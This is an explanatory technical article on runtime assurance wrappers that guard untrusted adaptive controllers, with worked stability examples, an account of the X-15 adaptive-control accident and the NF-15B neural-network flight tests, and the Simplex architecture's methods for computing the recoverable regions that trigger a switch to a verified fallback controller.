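# Runtime assurance wrappers for untrusted adaptive controllers

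## Feedback gains, stability and the parts of a wrapper

A runtime assurance wrapper is control software that sits between a machine and a controller that nobody has proved safe. It checks each action the controller proposes while the machine runs and, if the check fails, switches to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft. The arrangement suits controllers that learn, because engineers cannot recertify a controller every time it changes itself during operation, but the wrapper stays the same, so the proof about it can still hold.

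### Gains and the closed loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a robot arm. Its state, x, is a list of numbers, such as height, speed and pitch angle, that describes its condition at one moment. The controller measures the state and issues a command, u, such as a valve setting or a rudder deflection. In the simplest kind of feedback, the controller multiplies the state by a gain K to get the command, u = Kx. The plant and its controller together form the closed loop.

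Take a plant with a single state variable, where k counts time steps:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

With no command, any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at every step. A deviation of 1 passes 6 after ten steps and 95 after twenty-five. Putting u = Kx into the equation gives x(k+1) = (1.2 + K)x(k). The deviation dies out exactly when 1.2 + K lies between -1 and 1, so K must lie between -2.2 and -0.2. A gain of -0.7 halves the deviation at each step, and a gain of -1.2 removes it in one. A gain of -0.1 is too weak, and the state still grows by a tenth at each step. With a gain of -2.3, each correction overshoots zero by so much that the state changes sign and becomes a tenth larger in magnitude.

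Any gain inside that interval is a stabilising gain, meaning that if it is held fixed, the undisturbed closed loop returns to rest. The requirement that the gain stay fixed matters once a learning algorithm keeps changing K.

With several state variables, the plant becomes x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where A and B are matrices, and the closed loop is x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k). The eigenvalues of A + BK now determine stability, as 1.2 + K did with one state variable. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions, and they can be complex, in which case the state oscillates. The state returns to zero from every starting point exactly when every eigenvalue has magnitude below one.

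Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, use a small example that shows how little it can take to fail this test:

x₁(k+1) = 0.8x₁(k) + x₂(k)
x₂(k+1) = 0.8x₂(k) + u(k)

With no control, both eigenvalues equal 0.8, so the plant settles by itself. The mild-looking command u = 0.05x₁ moves one eigenvalue to about 1.02, so the state grows without bound. Even with no control, if the plant starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₁ climbs to about 2.05 before it fades. The eigenvalues determine where the state ends up, but they don't usefully limit how large it gets along the way.

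### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function gives a firmer grip on the whole path. It is an energy-like function of the state: zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increasing as the closed loop runs. For linear plants the usual choice is V = x'Px, where x' is the state written as a row and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero x. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, show how this reduces the question of stability to a matrix inequality. Replacing x by (A + BK)x, the requirement that V strictly decrease becomes

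(A + BK)'P(A + BK) - P < 0

where "< 0" means that the matrix on the left gives a negative number for every nonzero state. If the inequality holds, there is some factor r below one such that V shrinks to at most r times its old value at each step. After k steps V is at most rᵏ times its starting value, which goes to zero. Since V is never smaller than some fixed positive multiple of the squared length of x, the state has to go to zero with it. Nobody needs to compute a trajectory. For a linear closed loop the converse also holds: every stabilising gain has a matrix P that proves it.

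For the one-variable plant, V = x² is enough, because each step multiplies it by (1.2 + K)². In the two-variable example, the squared length fails because it more than quadruples during the run. V = x₁² + 10x₂² works, falling from 10 to 7.4, 6.7, 6.3 and 5.9 over the same run, while x₁ is still increasing. Each level of V also defines an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. For example, if V starts at 4 or less, it stays at 4 or less.

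There is no general method for constructing such functions for nonlinear plants. Vernade and colleagues describe much of the adaptive control research of the past three decades as attempts to construct them.

### How an adaptive controller arrives at a bad gain

Both tests need A and B, which are often unknown or drift as the machine ages or changes speed. An adaptive controller handles this by learning during operation. A common version estimates the plant from recorded states and commands, computes a new gain as if the estimate were exact, applies that gain, and repeats the process. Other versions skip the plant model and adjust the gain directly from the output error.

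Noise can make the estimate inaccurate. Suppose the controller of the one-variable plant estimates how strongly commands act (the true value is 1) and sets the gain to -1.2 divided by the estimate, which would cancel the deviation in one step if the estimate were correct. If the estimate is 0.5, the gain is -2.4, and at every step the state changes sign and its magnitude grows by a fifth. Any positive estimate below about 0.55 destabilises the loop.

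Lu and Mo demonstrated this failure on their two-variable plant. Their controller fitted A and B by least squares and recomputed the gain at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the trial they show, it learned a destabilising gain and the state grew exponentially, although the plant would have settled with no control. The doubling schedule makes the problem worse, because a bad gain stays in use for about as long as the entire run before it. One trial shows that this can happen, but not how often. Lu and Mo argue more generally that a gain learned from finite noisy data always has some chance of being destabilising.

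Good control also leaves the estimator with too little information. While the gain is constant, the command is a fixed multiple of the state, so the record shows only their combined effect and many different plants fit it equally well. Engineers therefore add small random movements to the command. The technical condition, called persistent excitation, is that the signals must keep varying in enough directions to determine every unknown. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the resulting conflict between probing and caution to Feldbaum's work on "dual control" in 1960.

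Unmodelled dynamics are harder to handle, because more data may not help. Suppose commands to the one-variable plant take effect one step late, so that x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k-1). The stabilising gains shrink to the range between -1 and -0.2, and the gain of -1.2, which is ideal without the delay, now makes the state grow. A controller whose model has no delay term cannot represent this error directly.

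Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that the MIT rule of 1958, which adjusted parameters down the slope of the error, could go unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Update laws built on Lyapunov functions replaced it, but Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982 that these could also fail under bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Later repairs work within their scope. For example, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that an update law with projection, which confines the adjusted parameters to preset bounds, keeps a one-variable plant bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes those in the 1982 work. Adaptive controllers can therefore come with proofs, but each proof applies only to a particular update law, and a different learning algorithm needs a new one.

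### The parts of a wrapper

A wrapper is designed so that the proof does not depend on the learner. The learner becomes the untrusted controller, which proposes either a gain or a single command. A monitor accepts or rejects each proposal. After a rejection, a fallback, the trusted controller, takes over, and a switching rule determines when control passes back. The monitor, fallback and switching rule make up the wrapper. The literature has many other names for these components, including "primary" and "backup" controller, "base policy" and "generator".

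The untrusted controller can be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues open with the case of a student pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly 9g while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, whose response did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

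Monitors differ mainly in what they check. Suppose the untrusted controller of the one-variable plant (without the delay) proposes K = -2.5 and the fallback gain is -0.7.

- A monitor that checks the gain computes 1.2 - 2.5 = -1.3 and rejects the proposal before it moves anything. This requires knowledge of the plant, and a proposal that is a gain in the first place. A neural network that outputs commands offers no K to test.
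- A monitor that checks the command compares it with what the fallback would do. The two differ by 1.8 times the size of the state, which is 0.18 at x = 0.1 and 18 at x = 10, so the same gain passes near rest and fails far from it. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, use this check.
- A monitor that checks the state works out where the command would take the plant, here from 0.5 to -0.65, and accepts if that point lies in the recoverable region, the states from which the fallback can bring the plant back without breaking a limit.

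Some wrappers add a dwell time, a least time that a controller must stay in use before the next change.

### Five different guarantees

Papers on wrappers use "safe" and "stable" for quite different results. For example, suppose the gain of -2.5 sits behind the command check, and the monitor rejects any command that differs from the fallback's by 1.8 or more, which happens once the state reaches size 1. From x = 0.1, the state grows in size by 30 per cent a step and passes 1 after nine steps. The fallback then halves it, the untrusted gain takes over again, and the cycle repeats forever. The state is bounded, since its size never exceeds 1.3, but it never returns to rest.

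A guarantee that the state returns to rest applies only to an undisturbed plant. Random noise at every step keeps even a well-controlled plant moving, and if the noise is Gaussian, a rare shock will eventually push the state past any fixed bound. Lu and Mo therefore prove that the long-run average of a cost that adds squared states and squared commands is finite. This average can be finite even if the state never settles and occasionally makes large excursions. In their simulation with the fallback engaged for one step at a time, the state kept oscillating around the switching threshold, and the cost bound still held.

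Hobbs and colleagues define safety as invariance, meaning that the state always stays inside a set where every limit is met. An aircraft flying a holding circle can stay safe indefinitely without coming to rest. They call stability the stronger condition because a stable region is also invariant, but the region still has to fit inside the limits. If the two-variable plant must keep x₁ below 2, the uncontrolled run from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 breaks the limit even though the plant is stable. If the run starts where x₁² + 10x₂² is below 4, x₁ cannot reach 2.

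Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) prove in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* that the system's distance to a chosen set of goal states goes to zero with probability at least 1 - ε, provided that the fallback alone achieves this. The basic guarantee has no deadline, but stronger assumptions about the fallback yield probability bounds on the arrival time. The wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations, so a robot that drives through a forbidden zone and then reaches its goal still satisfies the guarantee.

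### "Regardless of the algorithm's internals"

Hobbs and colleagues describe the assurance as holding for any primary controller. To earn that description a proof has to cover every sequence of proposals that could get past the monitor, including sequences that no sensible learner would produce. The one-variable plant allows a complete example. Let the fallback gain be -0.7, and let the monitor accept a command only if it differs from the fallback's by at most M. Then every command that reaches the plant equals -0.7x(k) + d(k), where d(k) is never larger than M in size, and so

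|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + M

Repeating the step shows that the size of the state after k steps is at most 0.5ᵏ times its starting size, plus 2M. This bound does not depend on how the learner produces the differences d(k), so it holds even if the learner is faulty or malicious. A constant difference of M holds the state at exactly 2M, so this monitor cannot guarantee that the state returns to rest.

Lu and Mo's two 2022 papers illustrate the requirement. The wrapper in the May paper checked the size of the state, and its cost bound depended on the size of A + BK, where K is the learned gain. The bound was finite for each gain, but no single finite bound held for all gains. The wrapper in the October paper checked the difference between commands instead, and its bound no longer depended on the learned gain.

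Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) state the strictest form of the demand in the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Their theorem covers untrusted controllers that have access to the true state and the monitor's list of approved actions, that retry after rejection, or that are replaced mid-run. The probability of breaking a limit is at most the monitor's risk of approving a set that contains an unsafe action, summed over all steps, plus the residual risk in the fallback's design-time certificate. The theorem requires a no-bypass rule, under which the untrusted controller can reach the actuators only through the monitor and anything outside the approved set triggers the fallback. Under those conditions, the choice of untrusted controller affects how well the plant performs and how often the fallback takes over, but does not change the bound.

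Some proofs require the learned part to have a certain property, which the wrapper then has to enforce. For example, Malaniya and colleagues need their learned estimate of future reward to have a finite upper limit, so they clip the estimate during operation.

The proof's limit holds for any learner, but it still depends on the plant. If the example above includes the one-step delay, the fallback gain of -0.7 still stabilises the loop, but a constant difference of M now pushes the state from rest to almost 3M, well past that limit. With the same delay, a fallback gain of -1.2 would make the loop unstable on its own.

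## Adaptive flight control: the X-15 accident and later limits on adaptation

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft with an adaptive controller, broke apart while descending from above 260,000 feet. Its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died, the only fatality of the programme according to Jenkins (2000), in *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle*. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The aircraft already had several parts of a wrapper, including a fixed-gain mode and automatic failure monitors, but they did not prevent the accident.

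### Why the gains had to change

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The aircraft climbed under rocket power, coasted out of the usable atmosphere, reentered it and glided to a landing, all in about twelve minutes. Dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air that lets the tail surfaces control the aircraft, ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

A gain that suits thin air can therefore be far too high at lower altitudes. The same thing happens to the one-variable plant if commands start to have twice the effect. The range of stabilising gains shrinks from between -2.2 and -0.2 to between -1.1 and -0.1. A gain of -2, which used to bring the state to rest, now makes it almost three times larger at every step.

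The first two X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had the Honeywell MH-96, which changed its own gains in pitch, roll and yaw. All three aircraft also had reaction controls, small rocket thrusters that turned the aircraft when the air was too thin for the tail to do so.

### How the MH-96 raised and lowered its gains

A simple electronic model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 subtracted the measured rate from this, multiplied the difference by a gain and used the result to move the tail surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft followed the model closely whatever its aerodynamics were at that moment.

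The MH-96 did not estimate the plant to decide how high the gain should be. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, it raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of oscillating, and engineers called that value the critical gain. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop formed by the servo and the actuator would start to go unstable. The circuit measured their amplitude and compared it with a fixed reference. Motors then lowered the gain if the amplitude was above the reference and raised it if the amplitude was below. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drives the change as

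y = |G(s)δ| - k

where δ is the adaptive controller's output, G(s) is the filter and k is the reference amplitude.

This works if excessive gain always produces oscillation in that frequency band and nothing else does. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that neither condition held in flight. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements also produced signals in that band, so they drove the gain down even when it was not too high. That error was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

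The opposite error was dangerous. A large, slow signal, such as a big stick command, could saturate the electronics and hide the small, fast oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain then climbed past its critical value and the loop went unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, then continued as a limit cycle, which is a self-sustaining oscillation. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll in this way, because the pitch commands had used up all the available tail movement. On the flight whose record it prints, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch and some roll.

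Slack in the mechanical linkages also caused the gain changer to raise the gain too far. Small movements never reached the tail surfaces, so the loop was effectively open, no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted upwards. The next disturbance large enough to take up the slack then closed the loop while the gain was too high. Engineers found this on a ground simulator and slowed the servos to match the actuators. They also made the gain fall faster once shaking began. Even so, the gain was away from its critical value most of the time in flight.

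There were good reasons to keep flying the adaptive system. It damped oscillations much earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain system did, and in the simulator it let pilots fly versions of the aircraft that were unflyable without it. But in most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two systems about equally, and Thompson and Welsh questioned whether the extra complexity was justified.

### The last flight

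Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc. The electrical noise lasted two minutes and 46 seconds and repeatedly drove down the MH-96's gains.

Low gain would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, but on a high-altitude flight it also switched off the thrusters. To save thruster fuel, the designers had used high gain as a sign of thin air. The thrusters came on when the average gain rose to the 90 per cent level and went off when it fell to 60 per cent. Thompson and Welsh say that engineers had set these levels from flight experience. During development, sharp stick movements had caused a milder version of the same fault, and the engineers had changed the switching logic so that brief dips in gain would not turn the thrusters off.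 The arcing lasted far longer than that, and the thrusters stayed off for nearly all of the coasting flight.

Adams had no cockpit indication of this. The thrusters also happened to come back just before several of his scheduled manoeuvres, so the aircraft responded when he tested it. Meanwhile, the heading drifted to the right. Shortly after peak altitude he began using a separate manual thruster control, but he apparently misread the attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the nose further off course. The automatic thrusters would have resisted that turn had they been on. By 240,000 feet the aircraft was pointing 90 degrees away from its flight path, and it entered a spin.

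In the spin, the gain changer failed in the opposite way. Adams's large control movements and the rapid rotation masked the signals that normally reduced the gain, so all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet in an inverted dive. The pitch gain should have been falling as the air quickly thickened, but seven seconds later the pitch loop went into a limit cycle. The horizontal tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees about every 1.5 seconds, moving at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled roll, so Adams lost effective control and damping in both pitch and roll. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation started, the aircraft began to break up.

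The rule that adjusted the gain contributed to the accident twice. It set the gain too low near the top of the flight, which disengaged the thrusters, and too high during the descent, which shook the aircraft apart.

### The fixed-gain mode

The controller had a fixed-gain mode, which pilots had used since the aircraft's first flight in December 1961. On that flight, Neil Armstrong felt a limit cycle in yaw at about ten cycles a second, and it stopped when he selected fixed gain for that axis.

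According to NASA, the mode's fixed-gain channels always ran in parallel with the adaptive ones, so no switching was necessary if an adaptive channel failed. Their gain was high enough for emergency flying everywhere and, at high dynamic pressure, lower than the critical gain. While both sets of channels were running, however, the fixed ones only set a minimum for the total gain. They did not limit the adaptive gain when it rose too far, so someone had to switch the adaptive channels off.

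Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams, the pilot, was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the manual thruster control, that he apparently forgot, and that doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. That was a lot to ask of a pilot in his position. Thompson and Welsh suggest that the lack of any warning, the violence of the motion or the g-forces may explain why he did not reduce the gain by hand, and Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, state that the accelerations incapacitated him. Even without the oscillation, he would still have had to recover from a steep, inverted dive.

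The aircraft's automatic monitors were designed to detect failed components. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope made things worse by disconnecting the yaw-rate signal because the yaw rate had passed 20 degrees per second. The gyroscope was working, and the aircraft really was turning that fast. Another set of interlocks prevented excessive gain after a fault in a gain-changing circuit. In the final dive, the gain-changing circuit worked as designed, but its input signal no longer carried the information it needed.

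A monitor for this failure could have set a gain limit based on dynamic pressure and switched to fixed gain when the limit was exceeded. That would have required air data. NASA lists not needing air data as one of the MH-96's advantages, but doing without it also removed an independent way to detect that the gain was wrong. An automatic switch to a trusted controller, the central idea of the later Simplex architecture, would at least not have depended on Adams.

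NASA's 1971 report still calls the system reliable and fail-safe. The record supports this for component failures, with only two persistent failures in 65 flights, but component reliability did not protect against a bad gain set by working components.

### How much of the accident was the controller's fault?

NASA's engineers blamed adaptation only in part. Thompson and Welsh note that the MH-96 had been added to an existing mechanical system, which let the pilot make larger commands than the electronics could handle. They argue that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. They still hold the adaptive feature partly responsible, because it was supposed to cope with such practical compromises.

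Barshi and colleagues note that managers had not required environmental testing of experiments they did not class as critical to flight, including the equipment that arced. Telemetry on the ground became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and one controller reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he looked good. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it on those signs. They still attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the limit cycle.

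The simulation by Dydek and colleagues gives a different account of the accident, and its explanation of the cause is less convincing. They model the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft then drifts about 15 degrees off heading, departs from its planned path near the peak, spins and shows a limit cycle in the adaptive gain. Unlike the real aircraft, it does not recover from the spin.

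The resemblance shows that such a failure could produce a similar crash, but it isn't good evidence that one caused the X-15 accident. In NASA's account, the noise lowered the gains and cut off the thrusters, but the model has no thrusters. Its four control inputs are the engine, two tail surfaces and the rudder. Dydek and colleagues describe the failure they simulated only as a set of sufficient conditions that may have led to the crash, which is about the strongest claim the simulation can support.

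### A redesign with a stability proof

Engineers had set the important limits on the third X-15 by test and judgement, including the range of permitted gains. High gain threatened to make the tail resonate, so they added a filter to suppress the resonance. The filter delayed the signal, which encouraged limit cycles, and they reached a compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain. Nobody had shown that every gain in the resulting range was stabilising in every flight condition, and the highest gains were not stabilising in dense air.

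Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 in their simulation with a controller that comes with a Lyapunov argument. It starts from a schedule of fixed gains, each calculated for a particular flight condition, and adds an adaptive correction. Near one flight condition, the aircraft obeys

dx/dt = Ax + BΛ sat(u) + d

where d is a constant disturbance and Λ is an unknown matrix that represents lost control effectiveness. The function sat(u) equals the command until it reaches the actuator's known limit and stays at the limit beyond that. A reference model describes how the undamaged aircraft would behave under the scheduled gain, and the controller adapts to reduce the error e between the two.

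When a control surface saturates, it cannot move any further, so the aircraft falls short of the reference. A simple update law would change its parameters in response. The redesign calculates the part of the error due to saturation, subtracts it, and adapts only to the remainder. The proof of stability relies on that subtraction. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents a controller of the same kind, which combines gain scheduling with an allowance for limits on actuator magnitude.

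In simulation, the redesigned controller recovers from the 80 per cent loss and completes the manoeuvre. The 2008 paper claims that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. That claim is too strong. The saturation term limits how far a surface can move, but in the real dive the tail surfaces had reached the limit on how fast they could move. The proof does not account for this rate limit, so it does not rule out the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft.

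### Neural-network corrections on the F-15

NASA returned to adaptive control with a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. A neural network added corrections to a conventional model-following controller, and in 2006 pilots flew with the network learning in real time. The system limited the corrections, and a monitor could disengage the network. This design was much closer to a wrapper than the X-15's, because the protection sat outside the part that learned. The research processor that ran the network had no redundancy, which made outside protection even more important.

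The project tested the network against deliberate failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe flights in which the control system simulated a frozen stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces. In other flights, engineers introduced an abrupt loss of stability, and pilots flew the aircraft with and without adaptation. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, took the earlier flights to show that the approach had the potential to improve performance, and set out to improve the network.

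A limit on a correction is difficult to choose when the purpose of the correction is to rescue a damaged aircraft. Take the one-variable plant again, with the fallback gain of -0.7 and corrections no larger than M, which cannot hold the healthy plant's state beyond 2M. Now suppose damage changes the plant's growth factor from 1.2 to 1.8. The fallback alone no longer stabilises it, and the state obeys

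x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + d(k), with d(k) no larger than M in size

A well-chosen correction can still bring the state back to rest, but only from within 10M of it. Beyond that, the state grows by more than M at each step, so no permitted correction is large enough to stop it. Doubling M doubles the region from which the network can bring the damaged plant back to rest, but it also doubles the harm a faulty network can do to a healthy plant.

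Flight tests can help engineers choose a sensible limit M for the failures they think of. For a proof, they would need to specify which kinds of damage the limit must cover and show that the aircraft stays within bounds for every correction the limiter allows. Even a successful flight test covers only the corrections the network made during that flight.

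## The Simplex architecture: guarding the state instead of the gain

A fixed limit on corrections applies in every state, even near rest, where a large mistake would do little harm. In the 1990s Seto, Sha and colleagues designed an alternative, the Simplex architecture, which lets the untrusted controller send any command as long as the plant stays in a state from which the fallback can recover it. The monitor checks the state, and in some versions the next command, but not the gain.

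### Why the fallback is simple

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and a short verified check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast routine runs out of time, the slow routine sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

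Control software rarely allows such a check, because often nobody can say whether a particular rudder command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore doesn't require commands to be correct. It rejects a command if the resulting state might leave the fallback's stability margin, and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is new, complex software that optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller is flying it. He doesn't describe a monitor that enforces this rule, so the example supports the choice of fallback better than the switching.

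*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, gives the model behind Sha's preference for a simple fallback over a vote among three complex controllers. Reliability is exp(-C/E), where C is the software's complexity and E is the effort spent on it, in suitable units. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single controller works with probability 0.90. If three teams each get a third of the effort, each controller works with probability 0.74, and a majority vote is right with probability 0.83, even if their faults are independent. If the engineers instead spend 9 units on the complex controller and 1 on a fallback a tenth as complex, at least one of the two works with probability 0.99. The system reaches that reliability only if a monitor always picks the working controller, so most of the difficulty is in building the monitor.

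The computer is also a source of difficulty, because Sha requires that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switch, and that the fallback always runs on time.

### Computing the recoverable region

Operating limits, such as a maximum engine speed, define the admissible states, but the monitor must act before the plant reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The recoverable region must exclude such states.

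For a linear plant, engineers can compute a region of this kind from a Lyapunov function. Let the fallback be u = Kx, write F for the closed-loop matrix A + BK, and take V = x'Px. The states with V at most 1 form an ellipsoid. If V decreases under the fallback, the ellipsoid is an invariant set, and if the ellipsoid also fits inside every limit, the fallback can recover the plant from anywhere in it. The task is to find the largest such ellipsoid. It becomes easy in terms of Q, the inverse of P:

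maximise log det Q, subject to

- FQF' - Q < 0
- a'Qa ≤ 1 for each state limit a'x ≤ 1
- c'KQK'c ≤ 1 for each actuator limit c'u ≤ 1

Maximizing log det Q maximizes the ellipsoid's volume, which is proportional to the square root of det Q. The first constraint is equivalent to the fallback's Lyapunov inequality, F'PF - P < 0, because a matrix and its transpose have the same maximum stretching factor. The largest value of a'x on the ellipsoid is the square root of a'Qa, so one inequality enforces each state limit throughout the region. The fallback's command is Kx, so an actuator limit is also a limit on the state, with c'K in place of a'. Every constraint is linear in Q and log det Q is concave, so a standard solver finds the global optimum.

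For the two-variable plant from before, with no control as the fallback and x₁ limited to between -2 and 2, the largest ellipse is x₁² + 7.72x₂² ≤ 4. At x₁ = 0 it allows x₂ up to 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the hand-picked function x₁² + 10x₂². The true limit is about 0.97. A run that starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.9 never takes x₁ above 1.85, but even the largest ellipse excludes that starting point because the real region isn't an ellipse.

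The method needs a linear plant and linear limits. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no comparably direct method exists for nonlinear plants. Foo's slides suggest that engineers might have to find the region by experiment for chemical processes, which often lack a precise model.

### Where the monitor must switch

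If the actuator in the earlier one-variable plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), can't deliver a command larger than 1 in size, the ellipsoid method with the fallback gain of -0.7 gives the region |x| ≤ 1.43. Beyond that, the fallback would command more than the actuator can deliver. A fallback that sends the largest available command in that case can recover the plant from a much larger region. Full opposite command takes a state of size |x| to 1.2|x| - 1, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is below 5. The recoverable region is therefore |x| < 5, because at 5 the state stays where it is and beyond 5 no controller can bring it back.

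The monitor has to act earlier than that. If it checks only the current state, it must allow for the worst command the untrusted controller could send, which pushes the state 1 further from zero. The next state then has size 1.2|x| + 1, which is below 5 only if |x| is below 3.33. So the monitor must switch once |x| reaches 3.33.

These boundaries include no safety margin. Starting from 4.9, the fallback needs 16 steps to bring the state back below 3.33, because near the edge it is barely strong enough to overcome the plant's growth. A disturbance of up to 0.1 at each step shrinks the recoverable region to 4.5 and lowers the switching point to 2.83.

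Inside the boundary, the untrusted controller can use a destabilising gain. With the earlier gain of -0.1, for example, the state grows by a tenth at each step. Starting from 0.1, it passes 3.33 after 37 steps. The fallback then brings it down to 3.08, back inside the boundary, so the untrusted controller resumes and drives it out again. The state then stays between 3.0 and 3.67 forever, with the two controllers alternating every step or two.

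Hobbs and colleagues call a wrapper "latched" if the fallback stays in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. If the condition here is that |x| falls below 0.5, the fallback runs for seven steps, the untrusted controller takes 27 steps to reach the boundary again, and the cycle repeats. Switching is less frequent, but the state still never settles.

Even a wrapper that never returns control to the untrusted controller cannot guarantee that the state will come to rest, because that controller might never drive the state across the boundary. The gain of -2.5, for example, is also destabilising, but with the actuator limit the state settles into an oscillation of size about 0.4 to 0.5, so a monitor set at 3.33 never triggers. Simplex guarantees only that the state stays within the limits engineers specified. On the X-15, those limits would have had to include structural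 loads, because the oscillation itself broke the aircraft.

### Boundaries computed beforehand or simulated in flight

Hobbs and colleagues sort wrappers into four patterns by how they recognise a recoverable state and how they respond to a bad command. To recognise a recoverable state, a wrapper can use a region that engineers computed beforehand ("explicit") or simulate the fallback while the plant runs ("implicit"). To respond to a bad command, it can switch to the fallback or make a small correction to the command.

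The explicit switching wrapper predicts the state one step ahead and checks whether it lies in the precomputed region. An accepted command keeps the state in the region because the monitor has checked the predicted state, and the fallback keeps it there because the region is invariant under the fallback. Both parts of this proof assume that the one-step prediction is right.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) extends the explicit pattern to nonlinear plants. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates the unsafe states from those in which the fallback keeps the plant safe. The method uses this function to derive switching tests that require little computation. In simulations of a microgrid, a small local power grid, the wrapper took control from a neural network only shortly before a violation would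 have become unavoidable. It kept the microgrid within its limits even when an adversary tampered with the neural network's inputs.

The implicit wrapper also predicts one step ahead, but then simulates the fallback from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the command if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in a small invariant set that engineers have already verified. For the two-variable plant, the ellipse can serve as that set. A simulation from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.9 enters the ellipse after six steps without breaking the limit, so the implicit wrapper accepts this state, while the explicit one rejects it. The simulation requires computation at every step and becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, but a larger verified set shortens it.

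The F-16's ground-collision system, which saved the unconscious student pilot, is an implicit switching wrapper. It compares the predicted path of its single recovery manoeuvre, which pulls 5g, with a digital terrain map. In a 1995 study to set its timing, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That margin depends on the terrain map, the aircraft's sensors and the aircraft being flyable, so the system disengages if a supporting subsystem has failed or the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre.

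### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch can produce abrupt commands, which wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. An active set invariance filter changes the command only as much as it has to. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u - u_des|², subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the proposed command. The constraint or constraints keep the plant inside a region where there is always a permissible command that will keep it there.

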